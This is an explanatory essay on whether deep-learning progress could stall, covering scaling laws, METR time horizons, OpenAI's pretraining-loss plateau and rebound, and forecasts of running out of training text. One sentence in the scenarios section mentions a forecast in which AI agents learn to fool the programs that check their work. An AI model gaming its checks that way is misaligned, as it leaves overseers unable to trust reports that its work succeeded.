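# Could AI research stall? Temporary and permanent limits of deep learning

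## What it means for AI research to stall

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers build a large network of simple computing units, show it examples, and adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. For more than a decade, AI has become more capable as developers added computing power, data and better training methods. AI research would stall if adding more of these stopped helping, or if developers had nothing left to add. The stall might last a few years or be permanent.

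The latest measurements show AI progress speeding up. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of one leading AI company by a nonprofit that tests AI models. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, have grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't see much of why progress sped up, and it is harder for them to judge how long the speedup will last.

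Whether AI research stalls matters for investment, regulation and safety. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite plans by Meta and OpenAI to spend $65 billion and $500 billion, respectively, on computing infrastructure, though the returns are still uncertain. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, since regulating too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. A temporary stall would give safety researchers time to catch up, but people might not use that time if they thought the stall was permanent.

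### How a current model is made

A neural network passes data through layers of connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and training consists of changing these weights.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, largely text, and the network predicts the next piece of each. An algorithm called gradient descent measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The average error is called the loss. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a model with broad knowledge but little training in how to use it.

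The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Sometimes people judge which attempts are better. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often judge by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning used to be a modest finishing step. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that the stages after general pretraining have begun to match and even overtake it in the amount of computing power they use.

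A trained model also uses computation each time it answers a question. Current models write out intermediate steps, try alternatives and check their work before they answer, and working longer tends to improve their answers to hard problems. The weights usually stay fixed at this stage, so what a model figures out in one conversation does not become a lasting skill unless developers train it again.

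AI research depends directly on computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms, and indirectly on the researchers who find the algorithms and the money that pays for everything. Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for a single leading training run costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

Genewein and colleagues combine three of the growth rates into one figure. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms let developers do about 3 times as much with each unit of compute. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year, so progress would probably slow but not stop.

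Algorithmic progress may depend on spending, although the sum treats the two as independent. The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) says it is uncertain how far better algorithms depend on continued growth in compute. If they depend on it heavily, one shortage would slow two of the three factors.

### Slowdowns, stalls and dead ends

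AI research stalls when progress on a stated measure stops, or nearly stops, for years, whereas in a slowdown progress continues at a lower rate. A temporary stall ends when a scarce input becomes more plentiful, or when someone finds a substitute for it or discovers a missing idea. A paradigm is a shared way of building AI systems, and the present one is to train large neural networks by gradient descent on large amounts of data. A paradigm reaches a dead end when it stalls permanently, because no amount of further input or refinement within it can reach the goal.

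Whether a stall counts as permanent depends on what has stalled. Hobbs and colleagues offer passenger aircraft as a historical parallel. Airliner speeds climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. It would still be wrong to say that aviation as a whole stalled, because it went on improving in other respects and military jets flew much faster.

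A stall in AI research can affect a single technique, the paradigm, or the whole field. For example, the returns from one technique, making pretraining runs bigger, could disappear while the field kept advancing by other means. Something a little like this has already happened. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from using more computation when models answer. Bigger pretraining runs still help, and the newer methods also work on large neural networks trained by gradient descent, so this was a change of technique within the same paradigm.

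People who ignore this distinction end up misunderstanding each other. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote an essay titled "Deep learning is hitting a wall", and readers have often cited later progress as evidence against it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replies that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling. He thinks much of the recent advance comes from symbolic tools around the model, such as code interpreters and verification, and he counts that as support for hybrid systems. Someone else could agree with him on every test score and still see the same systems as a success for deep learning. If the paradigm is defined as large networks trained by gradient descent, it includes a network that has learned to use a code interpreter, but where to draw the boundary is partly a matter of choice.

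Genewein and colleagues distinguish between evolving the current paradigm and replacing it. They count longer memory and learning after release as evolution, and a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure as a paradigm shift. They expect a new paradigm mostly when researchers reach the limits of the current one. On this view, if deep learning reached a dead end, AI research could stall only temporarily.

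### What would end a stall

A shortage of chips or electricity is temporary because it ends when somebody builds more factories and power stations, though this can take years. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that power will begin to limit the growth of training runs around 2030.

Money is less straightforward, because investors supply it only while they expect a return. In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak compare the bad case to nuclear fusion. If the cost of better performance rises faster than its value, AI worth much more than it costs might stay a couple of decades away indefinitely. The next step would be physically possible but not worth paying for until somebody found a cheaper method.

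Human-written text is a different kind of scarce input, because companies can't order another internet's worth of it. Developers are looking for substitutes, such as images, video, and problems that models generate and computers check. A stall caused by this shortage ends when models can learn as much from a substitute as they would have from the missing text. If no substitute is that good, researchers will need to find ways for models to learn more from less data.

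AI research could stall because it lacks a necessary idea. Learning continually from experience is a current candidate for that idea. More money may pay for more attempts to find it, but Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. The search could take a year or several decades, and the field has been through long "AI winters" before. Nobody could declare such a stall permanent for the field, because failing to find an idea doesn't show that none exists. The stall could still be permanent for deep learning if the idea required some other way of building AI.

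Only a proved limit is permanent by its nature. If a theorem shows that a certain kind of system cannot do a certain task, no budget will change that. But the theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and it can rule out the exact task without ruling out the version people care about. For example, no known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, such as finding the shortest tour through many cities, both exactly and quickly. Adding compute does little to help, as Genewein and colleagues note, but people often handle such problems well in practice with shortcuts and approximate answers.

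### Stalled on what, and short of what?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the model set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. At 80% success its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Whether the model appeared to improve on its predecessors therefore depended on the success rate used. One release cannot establish a stall, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the trends at the two success rates are very similar over the longer run.

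A test can also become too easy to measure further progress. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. A plateau above that level might reflect the limits of the tasks more than those of the models.

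AI may improve at a different rate on real work than on METR's test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the time horizon on real work, at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This suggests that growth was slower than forecasters expected, but not that it had stalled.

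Whether AI research has stalled depends as much on the goal as on the measure of progress. Deep learning might produce systems that prove hard theorems for decades but never a robot that can do housework, in which case it would be a dead end only for household robotics. Models might also level off when they are already good at breaking into computer systems, and that plateau could disappoint investors without reassuring people who work on safety.

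### Stall scenarios that others have drawn up

The best-known name for an AI stall is "AI-Fizzle", which Aaronson and Barak coined in 2023 for a future in which AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. They suggest this could happen for social and political reasons, which many would argue kept nuclear power from fulfilling its promise. It could also happen if making AI reliable became so expensive that people remained the better choice for most jobs. They think regulation would not matter much in this future.

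AI-Fizzle is mainly a claim about AI's effect on society, which doesn't depend only on research progress. Models could keep improving while law or cost kept them out of most workplaces. Research could also stop while businesses spent twenty years finding uses for the AI that already existed.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "Progress Stalls" scenario in which AI capabilities level off soon after 2025 and remain largely unchanged in 2030. This could happen if existing approaches both hit fundamental limits and are not followed by an innovation on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It could also result from public caution, government policy or a collapse in investment. However, they note that past progress makes some useful algorithmic innovation likely before 2030, and that scaling should bring some improvement even if the returns are disappointing.

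The paper also quantifies the difference between stalling and slowing. Its stall scenario doubles the time horizons that models had when it was written and holds them there, which gives 4 hours for software tasks at 50% success. In "Progress Slows", each doubling takes 30% longer, and software tasks reach 2 days by mid-2030. The stall figure was out of date before the paper came out in February 2026, because the paper used information up to October 2025 and METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5 passed 4 hours that December. Progress could still plateau at any time, but in software the plateau would begin from a much higher level than the stall scenario assumed.

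Other groups have described similar futures. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, models in 2026 hit a "data wall" and still struggle with basic reasoning, while AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work. The part about reasoning now looks wrong, since Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, among the AI results of 2026.

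Of the ways AI research could stall, the one least contradicted by events in 2026 is a variant that Hobbs and colleagues call "AI as a Narrow Tool". In this scenario, models keep getting better at mathematics and coding, but the gains do not carry over to other work, and progress towards more general ability stops. Steady improvement at long, messy tasks whose results no program can grade would be evidence against it. Further success in mathematics would not be, because the scenario already predicts it.

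## Falling returns from pretraining

The most direct argument that deep learning will stall is that pretraining brings falling returns. A bigger model trained on more text predicts text better, but each further improvement takes more computation than the last. Researchers have fitted a formula to this pattern. It implies that the computation needed will rise steeply, but it includes no point at which improvement stops.

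### The scaling law

A scaling law lets developers predict a model's loss before they train it. Researchers train many smaller models, record the loss of each, and fit a curve through the results. The best-known example comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

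L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, averaged over tokens (words or parts of words). N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the error from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the error from training on too little text. The constants A and B set the size of these errors, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

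E is the irreducible loss, estimated at 1.69, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can reliably finish the sentence "My neighbour's name is", however much they have read, so even a perfect model would get many such words wrong.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula attributes 0.08 of its loss to limited size and 0.16 to limited data. Adding the irreducible 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the predicted loss falls to about 1.81. That training run would need a hundred times as much compute, by the rule of thumb in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) that training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

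| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Loss above the irreducible 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 0.03 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only about 6%, but it removes half of the error that any model could remove. The second figure is more useful for judging how much room for improvement is left, although neither can be used to predict what the better model will be able to do.

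Under a power law, each further hundredfold increase halves the remaining error again, so the loss never stops falling. But if a leading training run costs $500 million, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, the next halving would cost about $50 billion at today's prices and the one after that about $5 trillion. The third row of the table would also need 140 trillion tokens of text, which may be hard to find. A stall would therefore come from running out of money or data, or from deciding that the next halving was not worth the price.

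In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the constants after reconstructing the data from one of the original paper's charts and finding that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their own fit gives an irreducible loss of 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With these constants, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89 and removes slightly more than half of the reducible error, so the returns fall at a similar rate.

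However, the two fits disagree about the irreducible loss, the lowest loss any model could reach, even though they use results from the same experiments. The original formula predicts that the larger model will reach a loss of 1.81, while the refit implies that no model can get below 1.82. Estimates of the irreducible loss extrapolate far beyond the models that researchers have trained, so they are weak evidence about how close pretraining is to its limit.

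### Benchmarks that have to flatten

People care more about what models can do than about their loss, so some sceptics have looked for a limit to scaling in benchmark scores. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (December 2025), Shukla plotted models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, against their training compute. Shukla concluded that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points, and that scale alone is therefore no longer a path to artificial general intelligence.

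The "one or two points" is a rough average. In the paper, the gain per tenfold increase falls from about 12 points at 10^25 operations to about 3 at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so models that already answer 90% of the questions correctly can gain at most ten more points, and somewhat fewer if the answer key contains mistakes. An accuracy curve that keeps rising therefore has to flatten, whether the models are stagnating or improving faster than ever. Shukla's curve reaches 90% accuracy at about 10^25 operations and 95% at about 5.6 times as many, which halves the number of wrong answers. That takes far less extra compute than the scaling law requires to halve the reducible loss.

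Shukla's method also assumes much of its result. Shukla chose a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that always levels off, and anchored it to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. Two points cannot show where a curve will level off. Shukla found that several other families of curves converged at high compute, but they all have a ceiling, and such curves tend to converge. The exponent is doubtful too. Shukla uses 0.34 for compute, but 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The corresponding exponent for compute is about 0.15.

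Shukla's forecast that the next generation of models would be only marginally better, at drastically higher cost, can now be roughly tested. Shukla put Claude 4.1 at about 10^25 training operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has since said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, some far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. With less than ten times the compute of Claude 4.1, Anthropic built models that improved at nearly twice the earlier rate on its capability index. They may well have gained only a few points on MMLU-Pro, because earlier models were already close to the maximum score.

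Shukla's claim that gains would have to come from something other than raw scale is better supported. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Shukla recommends more efficient architectures, better training after pretraining, and more computation when models answer, and adds that when a graph of progress flattens, someone tends to find a new way to improve models soon afterwards.

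### The race between cost and efficiency

Lu, writing in March 2026, accepts that returns diminish and asks what would have to happen for progress to continue. Lu first interprets "compute" in a scaling law as "logical compute", the amount of work that the model's calculations imply, which is separate from the energy, time and hardware a company uses to do that work. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, and networks that activate only some of their parts for each token all let a company do more logical compute with the same resources, and so move further along the same scaling law.

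Lu then adds time to the formula. If a developer spends the same resources every year and efficiency never improves, its accumulated compute grows linearly. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute, which would take the developer about 90 years. If efficiency doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, it takes about ten years.

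These results depend heavily on the exponent. Lu's own charts use 0.063, while Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give 0.15. With Lu's exponent, halving the reducible loss would take about 60,000 times as much compute, and the developer would need nearly thirty years even with a doubling every two years.

Efficiency has sometimes improved faster than this. Lu cites an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on one benchmark fell more than 280-fold in two years, so it halved about four times a year. Lu warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is about training and the second about the price of answers.

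Lu's conclusion that scaling requires repeated efficiency doublings follows almost entirely from arithmetic, at least for a developer whose budget cannot grow forever. But the paper doesn't show that the doublings will continue. Lu compares them to Moore's law, which was an expectation that the chip industry organised itself to meet rather than a law of nature. If the doublings stopped, the scaling law would still hold, but progress could become slow enough that most people would call it a stall.

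### OpenAI's flat stretch

In late 2024, journalists reported that the largest AI companies were disappointed with their newest training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected the reports that December. According to The Information, OpenAI's Orion model beat its predecessors, but by a far smaller margin than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed its large model, Claude 3.5 Opus.

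The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different explanation, saying that Claude 3.5 Opus had trained well and improved about as much as its size would predict, but that Anthropic preferred to use it privately to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge its outputs. Understanding AI points out that Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous large model and $15 for the medium-sized one. A company that can move most of a large model's abilities into a cheaper one has little reason to sell the large one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an unreleased model failed in training or succeeded and was kept for internal use.

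OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. When GPT-5 followed in August, many people found it less impressive than they had expected, and talk of AI progress hitting a wall resumed.

Outsiders could not check what had happened to pretraining until November 2026, when OpenAI published its models' losses in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI measured the losses (which the post calls log-perplexity) on text from its own codebase that it had held out of training. They are much lower than the losses in the scaling-law example, partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the two can't be compared directly.

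GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then barely changed for almost three years. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of about 0.904, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The loss began to improve with GPT-5.3 and fell below 0.8 during 2026. A model with a loss of about 0.76 then began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year.

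*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports two straight lines that METR fitted to the losses of the publicly named models. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Progress in the first period was less even than the straight line suggests. Nearly all of it came at the start, and a long plateau followed. A slope of 0.022 adds up to about 0.07 over a little more than three years, which is less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone.

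On this measure, OpenAI's pretraining did stall after GPT-4, with GPT-4.5 as a partial exception. GPT-4.5 was larger than the models around it and reached 0.876, so adding scale still lowered the loss. But it improved on GPT-4 by less than half as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. This fits The Information's account of Orion, which was fairly accurate but did not show that bigger models had stopped getting better.

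### What carried progress in the meantime

AI kept improving during the plateau, and by some measures it improved faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, about a year after GPT-4. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

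Pretraining loss does not register this kind of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it measures only how well the raw pretrained model predicts text, before reinforcement learning begins. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and helped to discover the first scaling laws for language models. He compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the results:

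| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had by far the best pretraining of the four models but still scored lower than both reasoning models. On a smaller scale, the same happened with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

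This helps to explain why GPT-4.5 seemed disappointing. Pretraining still worked, as GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its capability score was 10 points higher. But OpenAI was already getting a better return from a newer technique. Its o1 model, released earlier, scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress comes from sources other than better pretraining. The estimate covers open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or other data. Ivanov isn't sure that it holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it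 does, an end to progress in pretraining would slow AI progress considerably but not stop it, at least for a while.

The qualification "for a while" matters because the later stages of training depend on pretraining. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as a way to draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. It says GPT-4 was its first model that could make productive use of written reasoning steps, which led the company to build reasoning models. If so, the gains of 2024 and 2025 came partly from pretraining progress that OpenAI had made by early 2023. Those gains might eventually have run out without a better pretrained model, but pretraining improved again before anyone could find out.

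### Why the loss began to fall again

OpenAI attributes the fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to the automation of its own research. But it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that no large training run had yet used. The company then solved these problems and applied the accumulated research all at once, in a model known internally as "Spud", around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition. OpenAI also had a compute overhang (computing power it had not yet put to good use) and could quickly train still larger models. gw thinks that about five or six months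 separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for a large training run of three or four months.

gw doesn't claim to be certain, and offers this as the explanation that others should have to beat. It fits OpenAI's own statement well. It also changes the meaning of the plateau. A scaling law predicts what happens to the loss when a developer adds parameters and data, and it makes no prediction about a developer who adds neither. If gw is right, the flat stretch was mostly a period in which OpenAI didn't manage to do the experiment, so it was never good evidence that returns from scale had disappeared.

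Better algorithms can also lower the loss without more compute, because the constants in a scaling law describe one way of building and training a model. McCandlish's figures suggest that this has been important at Anthropic, where most of the 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10^23, and a hundred times that is about 6 × 10^25. Anthropic's models trained with roughly that much compute or less are probably much better than the 2022 formula would predict, although nobody can check this without measuring them on the same text.

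### Doubts about the figures

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible, partly because OpenAI admits that the set of held-out text is small. With a small test set, chance has more influence on the differences between models, and it could easily obscure one as small as the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3. Chance alone seems less likely to explain a fall of more than 0.1 across several successive models.

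A more serious concern is that OpenAI's test set consists of code. The company notes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of older models such as GPT-3, given what it trained them on. The same problem could affect newer models in the opposite direction. If OpenAI greatly increased the share of code in its training data in 2026, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on other text, and the acceleration would look larger than it was. Losses for the same models on general text would help settle this.

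A change of tokenizer may have distorted the earlier part of the graph. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 per token instead of 0.91.

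Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, GPT-4o was a bigger improvement on GPT-4 than the graph suggests, and the plateau was less flat at first. But the switch can't explain why the loss barely moved between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Companies could avoid the problem by reporting bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text and doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text.

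Some evidence comes from outside OpenAI. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's held-out set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so the two numbers are directly comparable. A second company has now gone well below GPT-4.5's 0.876, which makes it less likely that the fall came from a peculiarity of OpenAI's models. It could still come from a peculiarity of the test set, because both companies used the same one. Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

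Even if every number is right, nobody, including OpenAI, knows the irreducible loss of its test set, which is the lowest loss any model could reach. OpenAI therefore can't say how much of the possible improvement it has already made. Suppose the irreducible loss is 0.6. Then GPT-4, at 0.91, had 0.31 of reducible loss, and a model at 0.76 has removed about half of it. If the irreducible loss is 0.3, the same model has removed only a quarter. If it is 0.7, the model has removed more than two-thirds, and further pretraining can lower the loss by at most another 0.06.

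OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence. This is plausible, because a model that already predicts the easy tokens can improve only on the hard ones, and some of those, such as the next line of a difficult proof, may require real understanding. The belief is also convenient, because it lets OpenAI count either a fast or a slow fall in loss as progress. The link between loss and ability is weaker than OpenAI's post suggests, and Mowshowitz points out that the breakthroughs in mathematics came when many other things about the models were also improving. OpenAI concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

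### Calling a stall too early

By December 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss had hardly changed in almost three years, and the one much larger model of that period had disappointed people. This was reasonable evidence that pretraining had reached a limit, but the loss began to fall again within months. AI progress had not stalled in the meantime, since capability scores were rising faster than before.

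A plateau would be strong evidence of a limit if someone had added the inputs and failed to get the improvement that the scaling law predicts. OpenAI's plateau wasn't like that, if gw's account is correct, and the company did get a lower loss when it made GPT-4.5 larger. The public couldn't have known this because it saw only the models that companies chose to sell, and those choices also depended on what the models cost to run.

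It would be equally hasty to assume that the rapid fall of 2026 will continue, because a company can apply two years of accumulated research only once. OpenAI expects the next set of transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. If its loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it should get there from 0.76 in about five or six months. Since GPT-4, however, the loss has fallen by an average of only about 0.04 a year, and at that rate the same step would take between a year and a half and two years. The next few models should show which rate is more accurate. If the loss falls slowly, people will probably claim again that pretraining has hit a wall, and they will need to check whether developers scaled up their training and whether the models' abilities are also improving more slowly.

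## Running out of training data

Larger pretraining runs need more text as well as more compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. A developer who wants the most from its compute splits it between a larger model and more text, so four times the compute calls for about twice the text. Demand for text that doubles every year will eventually exceed a supply that grows by 3% a year, however large that supply is now.

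Under the scaling law, bigger models would then stop helping once limited text accounted for all the remaining reducible error. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a developer that had trained once on 300 trillion tokens could not get its reducible loss below about 0.04, however large its model. For Chinchilla, limited text accounted for 0.16. Pretraining would stall at a fixed loss, and how good the models were at that point would depend on how much text exists and how much a model can learn from it.

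### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the searchable web in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they later revised with figures for 2024. Researchers still cite the estimate. It uses Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the searchable web. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. All of these inputs are uncertain, so they also ran simulations over the plausible values, which gave a median of 510 trillion.

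| Source | Tokens (median estimate) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Searchable web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 trillion | not estimated |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 trillion | not estimated |

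Villalobos and colleagues expect 10% to 40% of web text to be good enough to train on once duplicates are removed. They also allow for developers training on the same text several times, which could make it go up to five times as far. In *Will we run out of data?*, the research group Epoch AI, where several of them worked, puts the resulting supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

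The largest training datasets held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues projected future demand by giving equal weight to this trend and to an estimate based on the compute developers were likely to have. In their median projection, demand reaches the whole stock of text in 2028, and the full range is 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 operations. Many developers train small models on extra text because small models are cheaper to run, and this could bring the date forward by a year.

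The date when training data runs out doesn't depend much on the size of the stock, because demand grows so quickly. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, a stock three times as large would last only about 15 months longer, and a technique that made text go five times as far would delay the shortage by less than two years. Avoiding the shortage in the long run requires either slower growth in demand or a source of data that grows along with compute.

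Earlier forecasts were too pessimistic. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites the first version of the estimate as predicting that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. By the time of the revision, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than hand-picked collections, which greatly increased the amount of text that counted as usable.

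The 2028 date may also prove too early, at least for some companies. By the rule that Villalobos and colleagues use, a training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, needs about 18 trillion tokens. That rises to about 40 trillion if the developer favours a small model to the degree the researchers think reasonable. The 2.4-fold trend would have reached nearly 60 trillion by 2026. Other companies may train on much more data, but few disclose how much.

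There are signs that good text is already scarce. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, says that limits on the quantity and quality of data are reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It argues that a lack of good internet text held progress back in 2025, and that reinforcement learning made up the difference. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than it had for years, which would be surprising if the company had nothing new to train on. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data in general won't. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that a shortage of data or energy will slow progress or make it plateau by 2030.

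Developers could look for text outside the public web. Scanned books are often well written, but there aren't enough of them. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a collection of about a million volumes from Harvard's library that contains 242 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate for the stock of public text. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But doing so would gravely breach users' privacy, the writing is often poor, and rival companies own different parts of it. Paying people to write would be too expensive. Ten million people typing all day for a year would produce about 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

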